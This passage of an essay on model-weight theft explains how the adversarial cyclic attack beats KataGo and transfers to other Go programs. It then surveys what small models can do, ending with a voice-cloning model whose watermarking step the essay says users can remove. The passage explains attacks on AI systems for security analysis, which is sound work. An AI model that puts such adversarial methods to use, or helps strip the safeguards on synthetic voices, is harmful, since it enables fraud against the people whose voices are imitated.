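Unlimited access to a working copy mattered more here than access to the weights. The researchers did examine KataGo's network to find where the misjudgement arises, and found that a few of the planes in its 26th layer react very differently to a ring than to an almost identical position without one. An outsider who could see only the network's outputs could not have found this. But the researchers did not need this finding to win, and nobody seems to have used it to fix the flaw.

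A thief with AlphaGo Lee's weights would have had this kind of access in 2016, when no outsider could query the program. Finding an attack might have been the most valuable use of a stolen copy before the match in Seoul. Human players can learn the cyclic attack from game records. One of the researchers, a strong player, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server in more than 90% of games, and won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Lee Sedol could in principle have learned such an attack too. Whether AlphaGo Lee had the same flaw is unknown, but in similar experiments, an attack by Timbers and colleagues won 65% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

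Today an attacker could practise on KataGo instead of a stolen copy, because keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it from weaknesses it shares with public models. The cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. But humans who understood its strategy have beaten both programs, as well as Tencent's Fine Art, whose weights are private.

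### What a few hundred megabytes can do in 2026

The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, and a model's size is a poor measure of its ability. The clearest example of a small model with extraordinary ability comes from Go. KataGo's strongest convolutional network is just under a gigabyte, and Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

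Shin therefore took a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, for the three games in July. He resigned the first when almost 29 points behind, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. The conditions also favoured him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

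Shin played ordinary Go and avoided complicated fights where he could. The world's best player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by good play, while a weaker player using the cyclic attack could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and still win. The same network can be far beyond human level in normal games and easy to beat in a few unusual ones, and a stolen copy would have the same strength and weakness.

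Other small models excel at a single task. GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in 2023, has 37 million weights, fewer than AlphaGo Zero's larger network. It was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025 by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has 7 million weights, or 28 MB, and can only solve puzzles in which the player works out a rule from coloured grids. In independent tests by ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains the puzzles, it solved 40% of the first set and 6% of a harder one, more than many language models thousands of times its size could at the time.

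General-purpose models of this size are much less impressive. Google's Gemma 3 1B, released in March 2025, is a 529 MB file when quantised for phones. It can summarise a page or hold a simple conversation. In Google's own tests, it solved 48% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it answered only 2% of short factual questions and scored 19% on a multiple-choice science exam where guessing would give 25%. Newer small models do better, but a file of a few hundred megabytes can hold only a small part of the knowledge in the largest models. A thief who wanted a capable general assistant would gain little from stealing a model this small.

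Small specialised models can still do harm. Chatterbox-Turbo, which Resemble AI released in December 2025, has 350 million weights, or about 700 MB at 2 bytes each. According to the developer's documentation, it can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, which is useful for audiobooks and for telephone fraud. Resemble AI gives the model away, so a fraudster doesn't need to steal it. The code adds an inaudible watermark to the output, but it is open, so a user can remove that step.
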